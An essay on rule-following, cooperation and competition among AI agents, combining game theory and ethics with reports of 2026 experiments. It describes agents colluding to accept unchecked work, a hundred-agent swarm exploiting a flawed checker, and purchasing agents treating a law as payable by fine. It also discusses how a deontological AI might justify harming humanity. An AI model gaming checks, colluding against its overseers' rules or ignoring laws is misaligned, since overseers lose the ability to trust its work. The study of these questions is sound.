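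- *q* is the chance that a constrained maximiser fails to recognise a straightforward one, which does recognise it and cheats.

A constrained maximiser starts from 1/3, gains 1/3 when it finds a partner, and loses 1/3 when someone cheats it, so it expects

1/3 + *rp*/3 − (1 − *r*)*q*/3.

A straightforward maximiser also starts from 1/3 and gains 2/3 when it cheats someone, so it expects

1/3 + 2*rq*/3.

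The constrained maximiser does better when

*p*/*q* > 2 + (1 − *r*)/*r*.

If half the population is constrained, constrained maximisers do better than straightforward ones only when mutual recognition (probability *p*) is more than three times as likely as exploitation (probability *q*). With *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.2, the expected payoff is about 0.43 for a constrained maximiser and 0.40 for a straightforward one. If *q* rises to 0.3, the straightforward maximiser does better, with about 0.43 against 0.42.

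| Share of population that is constrained | How many times likelier recognition must be than exploitation |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 90% | 2.1 |

Constrained maximisers therefore have trouble spreading when they are rare. If recognition is four times as likely as exploitation, they do better than straightforward maximisers only when they make up more than a third of the population. Selection would make them more common above that share and drive them out below it.

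In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) argues that Gauthier's case works only for a single rational actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers. This matters because the calculation above takes *r* as given, but if all the agents are choosing their dispositions, *r* depends on what they choose. When everyone else is straightforward, an agent that becomes constrained finds no partners and sometimes gets cheated, so it has no reason to change, and universal distrust is also an equilibrium.

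Gauthier also says a constrained maximiser must not accept every deal that is better for it than no deal. If others know it will, they can offer terms that leave it barely better off. It should hold out for nearly fair terms. This protects it but brings back the problem of agents that disagree about what is fair.

He advises agents that keep getting cheated to become better at telling who is sincere. But exploiters can also become better at seeming sincere, and a language model's disposition is hard to verify. Copies of one model may find it easier to judge each other's sincerity, at least if they know they are copies.

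### Is it rational to act on a useful disposition?

Gauthier wanted to show that constrained maximisers are rational as well as successful. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* summarises his argument in two steps. First, it is rational to acquire the disposition of a constrained maximiser because of the benefits it brings. Second, once an agent has that disposition, it is rational to act on it. The philosopher Derek Parfit rejected the second step.

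Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, imagines a man and a woman on a desert island who can each see the other's dispositions. The man always carries out his threats, and he plans to enslave the woman by threatening to set off a bomb. She protects herself by becoming someone who ignores threats, since there is no point in threatening such a person. Then, in a momentary lapse, he threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut. By Gauthier's reasoning, it is rational for her to ignore him and die. Parfit thinks this is absurd, because her good reason to acquire the disposition doesn't make it rational to act on it when doing so will kill her.

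Gauthier had narrowed his position by then, in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). According to MacIntosh (2022), he came to hold that it is never rational for an agent to act on an intention if it expects doing so to leave it worse off than if it had never formed the intention. On Gauthier's view, an agent should therefore not form such an intention.

This test separates promises from threats. Suppose tram agent A promises to do its share of the upkeep if B works first, and B does. A now gets 3 by working or 5 by shirking. Without the promise, both would have shirked and A would have got 1. Keeping the promise leaves A better off than never having made it, so keeping it passes the test. Ignoring the coconut threat fails the test if death is worse than the servitude that the disposition to ignore threats was meant to prevent. Gauthier's later view agrees with Parfit's on this case.

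The responder in the ten-unit game fails the test too. If it rejects an offer of 3, it gets nothing, but it would have got 3 if it had never resolved to refuse low offers. An agent that applied the test would therefore keep its promises and never make a threat that would hurt it to carry out. A population of such agents would avoid many commitment races. But one of them playing against an ordinary proposer would get 1 unit, while a responder that could bind itself would get 4. Competition may thus favour agents that keep Gauthier's rule about promises but break his rule about threats.

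Parfit's objection still has force against promises. When A decides whether to keep its word, B has already worked, and A would get 2 more by shirking. A can no longer affect what would have happened without the promise. Gauthier can answer that an agent should judge its plan as a whole, because an agent that judges each step separately can never persuade B to work first.

An agent that keeps its promises can prosper whether or not Parfit is right that keeping them can be irrational. If A cannot break its promises and B can see this, B will work first. But an agent that reasons about its goals might come to agree with Parfit after B has done the work, and break its promise.

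### Rules as stored calculations

The AI researcher Beren Millidge defends rules on different grounds. In a December 2025 talk, he argued that human values summarise the game theory of cooperation in a form that takes little thought to apply (Millidge, 2025). "Thou shalt not steal" condenses a long calculation about how victims and bystanders respond to theft. People can't repeat that calculation every time they see something they want, so they follow the rule and teach it to others. Later generations turn these rules into abstract ideas such as duty and justice. Language models learn these ideas from human writing, and Millidge thinks they understand them very well.

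Suppose breaking a rule raises an agent's payoff by 2 in one case in fifty and lowers it by 10 in the rest. An agent that identified every exception correctly would average only 2/50 = 0.04 more per case than one that always followed the rule. If checking for exceptions lowers the agent's payoff by more than 0.04 per case, it should follow the rule without checking.

Errors matter even more. Suppose calculation takes no time or resources and the agent finds every real exception, but it also mistakes a fraction *e* of the ordinary cases for exceptions. These mistakes reduce its average payoff by 0.98 × 10 × *e* per case. At an error rate of 5 per cent, it loses 0.49 per case through mistakes and gains 0.04 from the real exceptions. It does better than the rule-follower only if its error rate is below about 0.4 per cent. Even an agent that can calculate every case quickly may therefore make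 too many errors to benefit from doing so.

Millidge lists six conditions under which he expects competition to produce cooperative values like ours:

- **Roughly equal power.** Many agents can then band together against a bully. He notes that being stronger than anyone else is very different from being stronger than everyone else together.
- **Gains from working together.** Agents with completely opposed goals have nothing to trade. Two AI systems that want only paperclips and only staplers may have less to trade than people, who want many things.
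- **A need to prevent cheating and deception.** Anger at cheats, for example, helps to keep cooperation going. If AI systems could read one another's thoughts, they might cooperate without needing such values.
- **Memory and reputation.** Agents must meet repeatedly and remember who did what, as in the repeated games described earlier.
- **Communication.** Large groups can't cooperate easily without it. AI systems may be far better at this than people if they can exchange internal states directly.
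- **Limited computation.** Agents must find it too costly to work out exactly when to cooperate and when to cheat.

Millidge himself worries about the last condition, because AI systems that can calculate every case will not need values as people understand them, only "the endless calculation of when is the optimal time to defect". He adds that defecting might never be optimal, so such agents could still have something like a civilisation. They might also merge instead of trading, in which case the usual theory of separate agents would no longer apply.

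More computing power may not quickly remove the need for rules, because the other agents that an agent has to predict are also becoming more capable, and those that plan to cheat have reason to make themselves hard to predict. Two agents with simple, stable rules can predict each other with little computation. If both replace these rules with elaborate calculations, each may find the other harder to deal with than before. This gives agents of similar ability a reason to keep following rules, but it offers little protection to a weaker agent whose behaviour a stronger one can predict almost perfectly.

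### When an agent asks what a rule is for

Agents that reason about their goals have particular difficulty with rules they keep only as a means to something else. They can check whether a rule serves its purpose in the present case, and they will sometimes find that it doesn't.

Suppose A follows the rule "do your share" because shirking would end its cooperation with B. A would then lose 2 in every later month. With a monthly discount factor of 0.9, that loss has a present value of 2 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 18. Shirking once gains A 2. If A shirks whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected loss, it will shirk whenever it thinks the chance that B will notice is below one in nine.

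A's reasoning is correct in each case, but A ends up worse off if B can predict it, because B will stop relying on A for any job that is hard to check. On those jobs both agents will shirk and get 1 instead of the 3 they could each have had. A would do better if B could see that A was unable to look for exceptions, or uninterested in them.

A commenter on Millidge's talk challenges his account of values by distinguishing things people care about for their own sake, such as friendship, from habits they adopted because they were useful. People drop useful habits easily and often, and doing so doesn't take great intelligence. A child who asks her parents for lifts stops when she grows up, and someone who has used one kind of appointment calendar for years switches when a friend recommends a better one. An AI that cooperates out of habit may take a little longer to betray an ally than one that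 calculates each time, but it will do so once the idea occurs to it.

This is a strong objection to relying on limited computation. It suggests that a rule will last only if the agent treats it as part of its top-level goal. Miller and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about agents that need others to trust them. However, Herd's argument applies here too, since an agent that can ask why it has a subgoal can also ask why it has the rule. The reply about thirst also applies, because an agent may examine a rule at length and still care about keeping it.

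Training could produce agents that care about a rule or agents that follow it only when doing so benefits them. Both would behave the same way until breaking the rule benefited the agent. Even then, an agent's reason for following the rule may be unclear. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 may have refused to fix prices because it cared about the rule, or only because it expected someone to be watching.

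An agent could also restrict when it reconsiders its rules, for example by revising them only between agreements and announcing the changes before making new ones. It could then correct a bad rule without inventing an exception each time one was profitable. B can plan for a known exception, such as "I stop work if the tram line floods". An exception that A finds in private, after B has done its part, is much more damaging. But A can also ask why it should obey the restriction. Unless something outside A enforces it, the restriction holds only if A cares about it for its own sake, or if others can tell that A will obey it.

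### Does harsh competition strip values away?

A more pessimistic view is that competition will eliminate any value that doesn't help its owner survive. Millidge takes this view from Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*, in which the ancient god Moloch stands for competitive pressures that leave everyone worse off. AI systems can copy themselves very quickly, so their numbers could grow until resources are barely enough to keep them running. An AI that spent everything on growth would then outcompete one that spent anything on kindness or beauty. Eventually, the only AIs left would be nearly identical, and all of them would maximise power and reproduction.

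D'Alessandro's *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* cites the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks for the claim that competitive pressures will favour more intelligent and autonomous AI systems over less capable ones.

Even a small disadvantage can make rule-following agents rare. Suppose two kinds of agent start out equally common, and one grows 1 per cent less per round because it keeps a rule that brings it no benefit. After 100 rounds it makes up about 27 per cent of the population, and after 500 rounds less than 1 per cent. If the agents are software that can copy itself every hour, 500 rounds take about three weeks.

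Millidge replies with examples from ecology. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single super-plankton has replaced all the others. He gives several reasons:

- Additional investment in any one ability usually brings smaller and smaller returns.
- An organism has a limited energy budget, so it can't be the best at everything.
- Each species creates opportunities for others, such as those that feed on it.
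- When one species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, which reduces its advantage.

The hawk–dove game shows the last effect. Hawks can't take over completely because they do worse than doves when hawks are very common. When one agent in ten is a hawk, hawks average a payoff of 1.7 and doves 0.9, but when nine in ten are hawks, hawks average −0.7 and doves 0.1.

Millidge also points out that human kindness, loyalty and anger at cheats evolved under harsh competition. A group that cooperates can defeat individuals who don't, but it must deal with cheats to stay together. He doubts that relief from competition would protect values, because without selection they would drift at random, and most random changes are for the worse.

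The ecological examples show that competition need not make all agents alike, but this addresses only part of the pessimistic view, because a varied population can still contain nothing that people would value. The stable mixture of hawks and doves is diverse, yet each agent in it averages only half of what a simple rule would give it. The evolution of human kindness is better evidence because it shows that competition can produce agents that care about one another, though not how often this happens. One commenter on the talk replies that no natural force, including competition, systematically produces goodness.

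Another commenter warns that people's willingness to cooperate, even when it leaves them worse off, works well while people are the only players but may collapse when selfish, flexible, fast-copying agents arrive. In Gauthier's terms, their arrival would lower *r* and raise *q*.

The two sides are partly talking about different values. A rule that makes an agent a better partner, such as keeping promises that others can check, may gain the agent more than it loses and so survive fierce competition. A rule that protects someone who can neither reward nor punish the agent, like the rule in the 500-round example, only puts the agent at a disadvantage. The sellers that agreed on price floors were cooperating with one another and would have had no competitive reason to protect their customers.

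### Would rules make AI safe for people?

D'Alessandro argues that an AI could follow a respectable version of *deontology* and still be very dangerous. Deontology is the family of moral theories in which some acts are right or wrong for reasons other than their consequences. It appeals to people who want to build ethical AI because many versions have strong rules against causing harm and logicians have already formalised parts of it.

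His main example concerns moderate deontology, which holds that reasons against harming are much stronger than reasons for benefiting, though not infinitely stronger. The argument runs as follows:

1. Creating a person causes both pains and pleasures.
2. Causing pain is a way of harming, and causing pleasure is a way of benefiting.
3. Harming is wrong unless the benefits are dramatically greater than the harms.
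4. In a typical life, the benefits are not dramatically greater than the harms.
5. So it is wrong to create people.

An AI that accepted this argument might simply refuse to help anyone have children. But many deontologists think agents have a special duty to avoid their own future wrongs. If the AI expected people to use it to settle other planets, it might foresee helping to create at least 10²³ people. On some versions of the theory, it could justify disabling the roughly 10¹⁰ people alive now to avoid committing a much larger wrong later. On stricter versions, it couldn't harm anyone but could still try to persuade a few powerful leaders that humanity should die out.

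Other versions also have problems. Contractualist theories, which base morality on principles that nobody could reasonably reject, may forbid imposing serious harm without consent, and nobody consents to being born. For theories that deny that numbers matter morally, one proposal is to use a weighted coin toss to choose between saving a few people and saving many. If the AI had to choose between human extinction and the loss of half the population, this method would give extinction a one-in-three chance.

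An absolute rule against seriously harming people would be a flawed remedy. An AI that took it literally could do nothing, because almost every act has some chance of causing serious harm. If the AI ignored risks below some threshold, the threshold would be arbitrary. The rule would also give it no basis for choosing between options that were all above the threshold, even if one meant a thousand deaths and another meant extinction.

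These scenarios depend on an AI that follows a moral theory even to extreme conclusions. People who discover that their moral theory recommends extinction usually take this as evidence against the theory, and D'Alessandro says we can't rely on an AI to do the same. Current language models may be less literal than he fears, because they have learned from much human common sense as well as from moral theory. But the danger would grow if an agent worked out its principles systematically and gave them priority over its other reactions. Herd's example of an agent that forces people to be safe is very close to D'Alessandro's. D'Alessandro concludes that safety should come first when the possible harm is catastrophic, not that teaching AI systems ethics is pointless.

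Rules that AI systems develop among themselves could also fail people by leaving them out. The rule "the holder keeps it" remains stable even if one agent always arrives second. That agent gets nothing from any meeting, but giving way is still its best choice because a fight would be worth −1. People who compete with much faster software could be in that position.

Gauthier's condition has a similar gap. When half the population is constrained, the required ratio of recognition to exploitation is 1 divided by the gain from cooperating. In the example above, the gain is 1/3, so the required ratio is 3. If cooperating with a person adds only 0.01 to an AI's payoff, the required ratio rises to 100. People would also be worse than other AI systems at recognising a cheat, which would lower the actual ratio and make the condition even harder to meet.

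Several comments on Millidge's talk make the same point without the arithmetic. One says that human cooperation developed among people of similar power, and that the way people treat other animals is not encouraging. Another compares a society of AI systems to a world that contains only corporations, which can have reputations and keep agreements even though the world contains no one whose welfare matters.

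Millidge admits that he has no good answer. He suggests giving as many AI systems as possible overlapping values that are decent for people, so that they would band together against systems without those values. He also suggests connecting human brains more directly to AI systems so that people can take part. For now, people own the computers that agents run on and can switch them off, so agents that want to keep running have a reason to make deals with people. That reason will weaken if agents gain control of the computers.

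## Do AI agents keep rules when breaking them pays?

An agent that follows a rule only as a means to another goal should drop the rule once breaking it serves that goal better. Several experiments in 2026 gave language-model agents a clear rule and a reward for breaking it.

### A rule that rewards its breakers

In *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) had pairs of agents check each other's work. In each of ten episodes, each agent did its own task, such as testing code or searching a database. The two then exchanged messages, and each accepted or rejected the other's work. The rule allowed an agent to accept only if it had received the complete log of what the other had done. But the agents could exchange only about 1,000 characters per episode, and the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita gives the average log length as 5,289 characters, so an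 agent that kept the rule had to reject every time.

The reward favoured accepting the partner's work. Both agents earned 10 points for each verdict that was correct about the work. If the work is right with probability *p*, accepting it unseen earns 10*p* points on average, and rejecting it earns 10(1 − *p*). In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) later ran the same game with Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba that solved 87 per cent of its tasks. At that rate, accepting earns an average of 8.7 points and rejecting 1.3. The agents were also told after each episode whether their verdicts had been correct, so an agent that kept the rule was usually told it had been wrong.

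Shi and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 and versions of Claude, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek. According to Luo and colleagues, both agents began accepting work without the log in 93.6 per cent of the ten-episode sequences, but never in the first episode. Rzeczpospolita reports that the practice persisted in 79 per cent of sequences and that 66 per cent of all episodes ended with both agents breaking the rule.

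The agents colluded in the sense that they cooperated against the rule they were supposed to enforce. This is much easier to sustain than a price agreement because neither agent can gain by betraying the other. They share every reward, so accepting adds 7.4 points to each agent's expected total whatever the partner does, and neither needs a promise or a threat to cooperate.

That may be why the agents often managed without an agreement. Rzeczpospolita describes three routes and the model that most favoured each:

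- **Open agreement.** The agents discussed the problem and agreed to accept each other's work. Gemini 3.7 Flash did this in 90 per cent of its trials.
- **Imitation.** One agent accepted, the reward followed, and the other then lowered its standards too. This accounted for 62.5 per cent of cases with GPT-5.6 Luna.
- **Silent parallel choice.** Both agents decided separately to ignore the rule, as happened in 68 per cent of cases with Claude Opus 4.6.

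### Did the agents weigh the rule or reinterpret it?

The system prompt told agents to maximise their reward *while complying with* the rule. The rule therefore limited how they could earn points, and an agent that weighed compliance against points had misread the instruction.

Some agents do seem to have calculated whether breaking a rule would pay, but one result is hard to explain by calculation alone. Rzeczpospolita reports that when Shi and colleagues paid agents for accepting work whether or not it was correct, joint rule-breaking by Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 72 per cent to zero. An agent that was only maximizing points would have accepted even more readily. The newspaper's explanation is that the model broke the rule only when it could justify doing so by the larger aim of judging the work correctly.

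The agents' private notes support this explanation. After each episode, every agent wrote a short reflection that only it could read later. Luo and colleagues examined the study's public records and found that 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote a reflection loosening the rule before they first broke it. Agents that had been rejecting accepted in the next episode 63.8 per cent of the time after such a reflection and 11.4 per cent of the time after any other. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97.2 per cent and zero. The pattern looks like goal reasoning, in which the agent considers what the rule is for, concludes that good evidence is enough, and treats the exact wording as guidance. However, a reflection might only record a decision that the agent would have made anyway.

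Models facing similar incentives also broke the rule at very different rates. On ten of the original task sequences, all ten models solved between 82 and 92 per cent of their tasks, so their incentives were similar. Both agents broke the rule in 85 per cent of episodes with Gemini 3.7 Flash, but in only 14 per cent with Google's open model Gemma 4 31B.

### When the reward stops

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied what keeps the practice going once it has started. He used a version of the game with only code-checking tasks and an even tighter limit on messages. He let each pair play until both agents had accepted without the log in two episodes, then saved the history. He resumed each of these histories, 15 for each of three models, several times with one thing changed. The table shows how often both agents kept accepting without the log.

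| Change after the practice had formed | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops with a notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with a message naming the breach | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

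A case-by-case maximiser would also go on accepting if the reward stopped without notice, because its prompt would still lead it to expect points. But after the notice, an agent knows that no verdict earns points, so it gains nothing by breaking the rule and still has an instruction to keep it. Pairs that had never received a reward always kept the rule, while previously rewarded pairs mostly broke it, and Luna's rate stayed at 59 per cent even when Cahyono also deleted the reward objective from its prompt.

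The unexplained penalty is a weaker test. Accepting correct work now earned 10 points and lost 10, so an agent scored the same whether it accepted or rejected it. An agent trying to maximise its score would have chosen to reject if it knew about the penalty, because rejecting faulty work earned 10 points and accepting it lost 10. But an agent had only four episodes to discover this, and most of the work it saw was probably correct.

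The agents weren't just acting out of habit. Cahyono took histories from before the practice had formed, mostly rejections, and changed the rule to let agents accept on the basis of a summary. They accepted in 88 of their first 90 verdicts. In a small pilot with Luna, he also let agents remember only their last five episodes after the reward had stopped without notice. Both agents accepted in 24 per cent of the next five episodes and in none of the five after that, while pairs with full memories stayed at 72 per cent. The agents with short memories could still remember breaking the rule without a reward, but the practice ended once they could no longer remember the rewarded episodes.

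A better explanation, which Cahyono prefers, is that the rewarded episodes taught the agents that a summary is good enough evidence. If rules are stored calculations, as Millidge argues, these agents seem to have stored an exception to one. They kept using it after the reason for it was gone, whereas a true case-by-case maximiser would have checked again.

These rates may overstate how persistent collusion is, because Cahyono used only pairs that had begun colluding within ten episodes. The result also depends on the task. When Luna searched databases instead of checking code, the notice nearly ended collusion, with both agents accepting in only 1 of 25 episodes.

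### Does a new partner pick it up?

Cahyono also replaced one agent in each pair with a new one that had no memory. After the reward stopped, the old agent still accepted without the log in 73 per cent of its verdicts for Luna, 99 per cent for DeepSeek and 56 per cent for Gemini, but the new agent never did. Talking to a rule-breaker was therefore not enough to spread the practice, though this is a limited test of imitation because Cahyono had also switched off the feedback that revealed the partner's verdicts.

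Newcomers started to accept while the reward and feedback were still in place. We can separate the effect of the partner's example from that of the reward by comparing these newcomers with agents in pairs where both were new.

| Share of verdicts that accepted without the log | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer beside an experienced rule-breaker | 40% | 79% | 49% |
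| New agent beside another new agent | 31% | 79% | 22% |

Only Gemini shows a clear effect. The other two models seem to have learned mostly from the reward. The reward may also explain much of the apparent imitation in the original study, where the second agent could see that accepting had been rewarded.

Replacing one agent didn't reliably stop joint rule-breaking while the reward continued. It returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs with Luna, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new, because only one agent had to change its behavior. It also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer was a different model. By contrast, according to work that Cahyono cites, collusion between simple pricing algorithms tends to break down with a new rival, because each has learned to play against one particular opponent. A language model that has concluded that a summary is sufficient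 can apply that conclusion whichever agent it is paired with.

### Is an impossible rule a fair test?

Critics can object that the experiment sets agents up to fail. If no log can ever arrive, checking is pointless, and a sensible employee would tell a manager that the procedure doesn't work, but the agents had no manager to tell. Cahyono partly agrees, and calls accepting a summary under such a rule a reasonable adaptation. He finds it harder to justify that agents keep doing so after the reward has stopped.

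But agents could always keep the rule by rejecting work, though they lost some points by doing so. The rule also served a purpose, because about 13 per cent of the work in Luo and colleagues' runs was wrong. Untrained agents accepted about four-fifths of the faulty work.

The strongest evidence that Qwen3.6 also breaks rules it can follow comes from a version of the game in which the log could be sent. Half the time, Qwen3.6 still didn't receive a complete copy from its partner. It could have rejected the work in those cases, but it accepted about 95 per cent of the time. The figure is much the same under a looser check that ignores formatting differences.

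Cahyono's test of a repaired channel, which could carry complete logs, looks more encouraging. When he planted faulty work, agents that had been colluding accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases. These agents used the logs they had, but Luo and colleagues' result shows that an agent may not insist on evidence that is missing.

Luna's rule-breaking also didn't extend to lying. In another pilot, an auditor asked each agent whether it had received the log, and an honest "no" would make its partner lose 10 points. Luna never lied in 60 answers, although it had accepted without the log in most of those episodes. This is some evidence that breaking one unworkable rule doesn't make an agent careless about rules in general.

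Tests that use ordinary rules are a better guide to how agents behave day to day. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) gave twelve models the job of a company's purchasing assistant. The law required large purchases to come from suppliers with an environmental certificate, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the prompt stated the requirement without mentioning a penalty, ten models complied every time. When it added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, seven of the twelve complied less often, including Gemini 3 Flash, whose compliance fell from 100 to 34 per cent.

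A maximiser would have done the opposite, because even a small expected fine is a better reason to comply than no fine. The models apparently didn't calculate whether to comply until the prompt mentioned a fine, and some of them then treated the law as something the company could pay to ignore. They were usually open about this, and the model's stated reasoning mentioned the rule in 96 per cent of the more than 6,000 violations across the study.

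Gemma 4 31B broke the log rule far less often than any other model, but it was among the worst here, falling from 100 to 48 per cent. Whether a model keeps rules seems to depend heavily on the kind of incentive to break them, so one test can't establish that it generally keeps them.

### A hundred agents racing to solve problems

*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which agents competed, unlike those in the verification game, which gained by helping each other. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, reports that 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro were given 71 mathematics problems. Their prompt forbade cheating and warned that any agent caught would get no credit. They could talk publicly or privately, and every accepted solution went into a shared library. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told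 not to cheat. 14% did anyway* adds that the first agent to submit an accepted solution closed that problem to the others.

After about an hour, the agents had correctly solved 37 problems. One agent then found a flaw in the automatic checker. The method for exploiting it spread through the library, and 27 minutes later the agents had used it to get the remaining 34 problems marked as solved.

According to Clark, nine agents cheated without much hesitation, five hesitated and then joined in, 24 refused and reported the cheating, and 62 never noticed it. The headline figure of 14 per cent understates how often agents cheated when they knew about the flaw, because it includes those that didn't know. Of the 38 that knew, 14 cheated, or 37 per cent.

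An agent could keep this rule by working honestly, but honest work became less likely to earn credit. Suppose an agent at first thinks that a false solution has a 10 per cent chance of getting past the checker and that an honest attempt has a 30 per cent chance of finishing first. Honest work is the better choice. After the agent sees false solutions accepted and problems disappearing, it might raise the first estimate to 80 per cent and lower the second to 5 per cent. Cheating is now much better for an agent that wants only credit, even if it has no wish to be like its peers.

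The five late converts fit this account. According to Clark, some concluded that the threat of punishment was a bluff, and some gave up after cheats repeatedly beat them to a solution. They learned from their peers whether the rule was worth keeping, rather than simply conforming. The same question arises about the attack on Hugging Face, where Anderson says it isn't yet clear how strongly the behaviour spread.

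The 24 agents that reported the cheating are the best evidence in these experiments that some agents keep a rule when breaking it would benefit them. They ran on the same model as the cheats, were under the same prohibition, and could have used the same flaw. Self-interest may partly explain their reports, because disqualifying the cheats would have reopened the problems, and some of the reporting agents asked for that. At least one also suspected that the exercise was a test of its honesty. The two groups also overlapped, since some agents that cheated reported the flaw too.

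Their reports had no effect during the run. Nobody was monitoring the channel for complaints, and the agents couldn't remove a false solution or penalise whoever had submitted it. They therefore lacked the threat of retaliation that can sustain cooperation in repeated games. The Next Web reports that the pattern recurred in independent runs.

### Training an agent to keep the rule

Developers could try to make rule-breaking unprofitable by penalising its bad results. Luo and colleagues show why this is difficult in the verification game. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and accepting faulty work loses a further λ. Accepting unseen work is then worth *p* − (1 − *p*)(1 + λ), and rejecting it is worth 1 − 2*p*. Accepting is better unless

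λ ≥ (4*p* − 2)/(1 − *p*).

The penalty has to be about 11 times the reward for a correct verdict when agents are right 87 per cent of the time, and 36 times the reward when they are right 95 per cent of the time. Checking agents case by case becomes harder to justify as they become more reliable.

Luo and colleagues instead trained Qwen3.6 with a reward that depended on the evidence. The model lost a point for accepting work without the log, even if the work was correct, and received no penalty for rejecting work without it. After 192 practice games of six episodes each, both agents broke the rule in 1 per cent of episodes in full ten-episode games, down from 65 per cent before training. The agents still solved about as many of their own tasks as before.

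The trained agents played with the same prompts and the same discouraging feedback as before. After reading that a rejection had been wrong, they wrote a reflection that loosened the rule 32 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent before training. They acted on such a reflection in only 9 per cent of cases, down from 72 per cent, so an agent can apparently doubt a rule and still keep it.

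A trained agent also mostly kept the rule when paired with an untrained partner, accepting without the log in 8.5 per cent of its verdicts. The partner still broke the rule almost as often as it would have with another untrained agent. So far the training has worked for one rule in one game, and it requires something outside the agents' control to confirm that the evidence arrived.

Restraint also lowers the trained agent's expected score, which is 7.4 points per episode below that of a rule-breaker with the same partner. A developer who then chose which agents to keep by their scores would again favour the rule-breakers.

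## Does more reasoning make agents more cooperative, and which strategies spread?

Competition can affect how agents behave in three ways. An agent can reason within a single episode that breaking a rule would help it compete, and then break the rule. A developer can train a model on the results of many episodes, which changes its weights. Or people can copy, buy or keep the agents that score best, without changing any of them. In the log experiment, agents loosened the rule through their own reasoning, and Luo and colleagues used training to restore it. A developer who kept only the top scorers would have undone the effect of that training. Because the three processes can have opposite effects, an experiment on one is weak evidence about the others.

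### Reasoning in public goods games

In a *public goods game*, each player can contribute to a common pot, which grows and is then divided equally among the players. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a version in which four players start with 100 points each and contribute either all or none of them. The pot doubles, so each contribution of 100 returns 50 to every player, including the contributor. Each player ends with 200 points if all four contribute and 100 if none do, but a player that keeps its points while the other three contribute ends with 250 (100 + 150). Whatever the others do, a player ends with 50 fewer points if it contributes than if it keeps its points.

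OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 single games when it answered directly. When Li and Shirado made it write out its reasoning first, its cooperation rate fell by about 60 per cent with five or six steps, and the rate was 33 per cent with 15 steps. Asking the model to reflect on its first answer and respond again had a similar effect. The prompt never told the model what to aim for, but in one trial the model supplied a selfish goal itself, when the last of its five reasoning steps was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest".

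Li and Shirado also compared models from four companies. The table shows how often each cooperated in 100 single games.

| Models without and with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma: without | Prisoner's dilemma: with | Public goods: without | Public goods: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95 | 16 | 96 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96 | 3 | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 3 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
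| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 100 | 96 | 99 | 93 |

The first three rows compare models that also differ in training, so they mix the effect of reasoning with that of how the companies taught the models to reason. Only the last row compares the same model with reasoning on and off, and the effect there is small.

In a repeated version, groups of four played ten rounds without knowing how many there would be. Groups of GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of o1 agents earned 740. These figures appear to be the group's total gain compared with every agent keeping all its points. Each contribution adds 100 points to that gain, so four agents can gain at most 4,000 in ten rounds.

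In groups of two GPT-4o agents and two o1 agents, GPT-4o began by contributing 95 per cent of the time and o1 20 per cent. GPT-4o then contributed less often and o1 more often, until the agents contributed less than half the time overall. Within these groups o1 earned more than GPT-4o, but groups with more o1 agents earned less.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in a longer game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens, joined one of two groups and chose how much to put into that group's pot, which grew by 60 per cent. In one group, members could then spend 1 token to add 1 to another member's total or deduct 3 from it. The prompts again stated no goal.

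Reasoning models contributed between 5.4 and 12.6 tokens on average, compared with between 13.7 and 18.7 for models without special training in reasoning. People in the experiment that inspired the game averaged 18.3. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed the least, and its contributions eventually fell to zero. Its written explanation was that contributing nothing maximised its payoff when no one could punish it.

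In one comparison from the same data, by contrast, OpenAI's o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning setting rose from low to medium to high (9.3, 11.1 and 12.6 tokens), yet it earned less (43.7, 41.5 and 37.0 tokens a round). The rules of the game suggest that the agents' losses at the high setting came from retaliation rather than free-riding. If no one contributes, each agent earns 40 tokens a round. Each contributed token adds 0.6 to the group's total, so average contributions of 12.6 should have raised average earnings to about 47.5. Rewards only move tokens between agents, but each punishment destroys 4, so the shortfall of about 10.5 tokens corresponds to about 2.6 punishments per agent per round. The high setting was run only once, but the losses at the medium setting follow the same pattern.

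### Newer models

By 2026, the contrast between reasoning and non-reasoning models was much less clear. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. When the agents played once, with nothing to enforce cooperation, all the newer models nearly always defected. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so whether its reasoning was on or off. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, and it did so less often in the public goods game.

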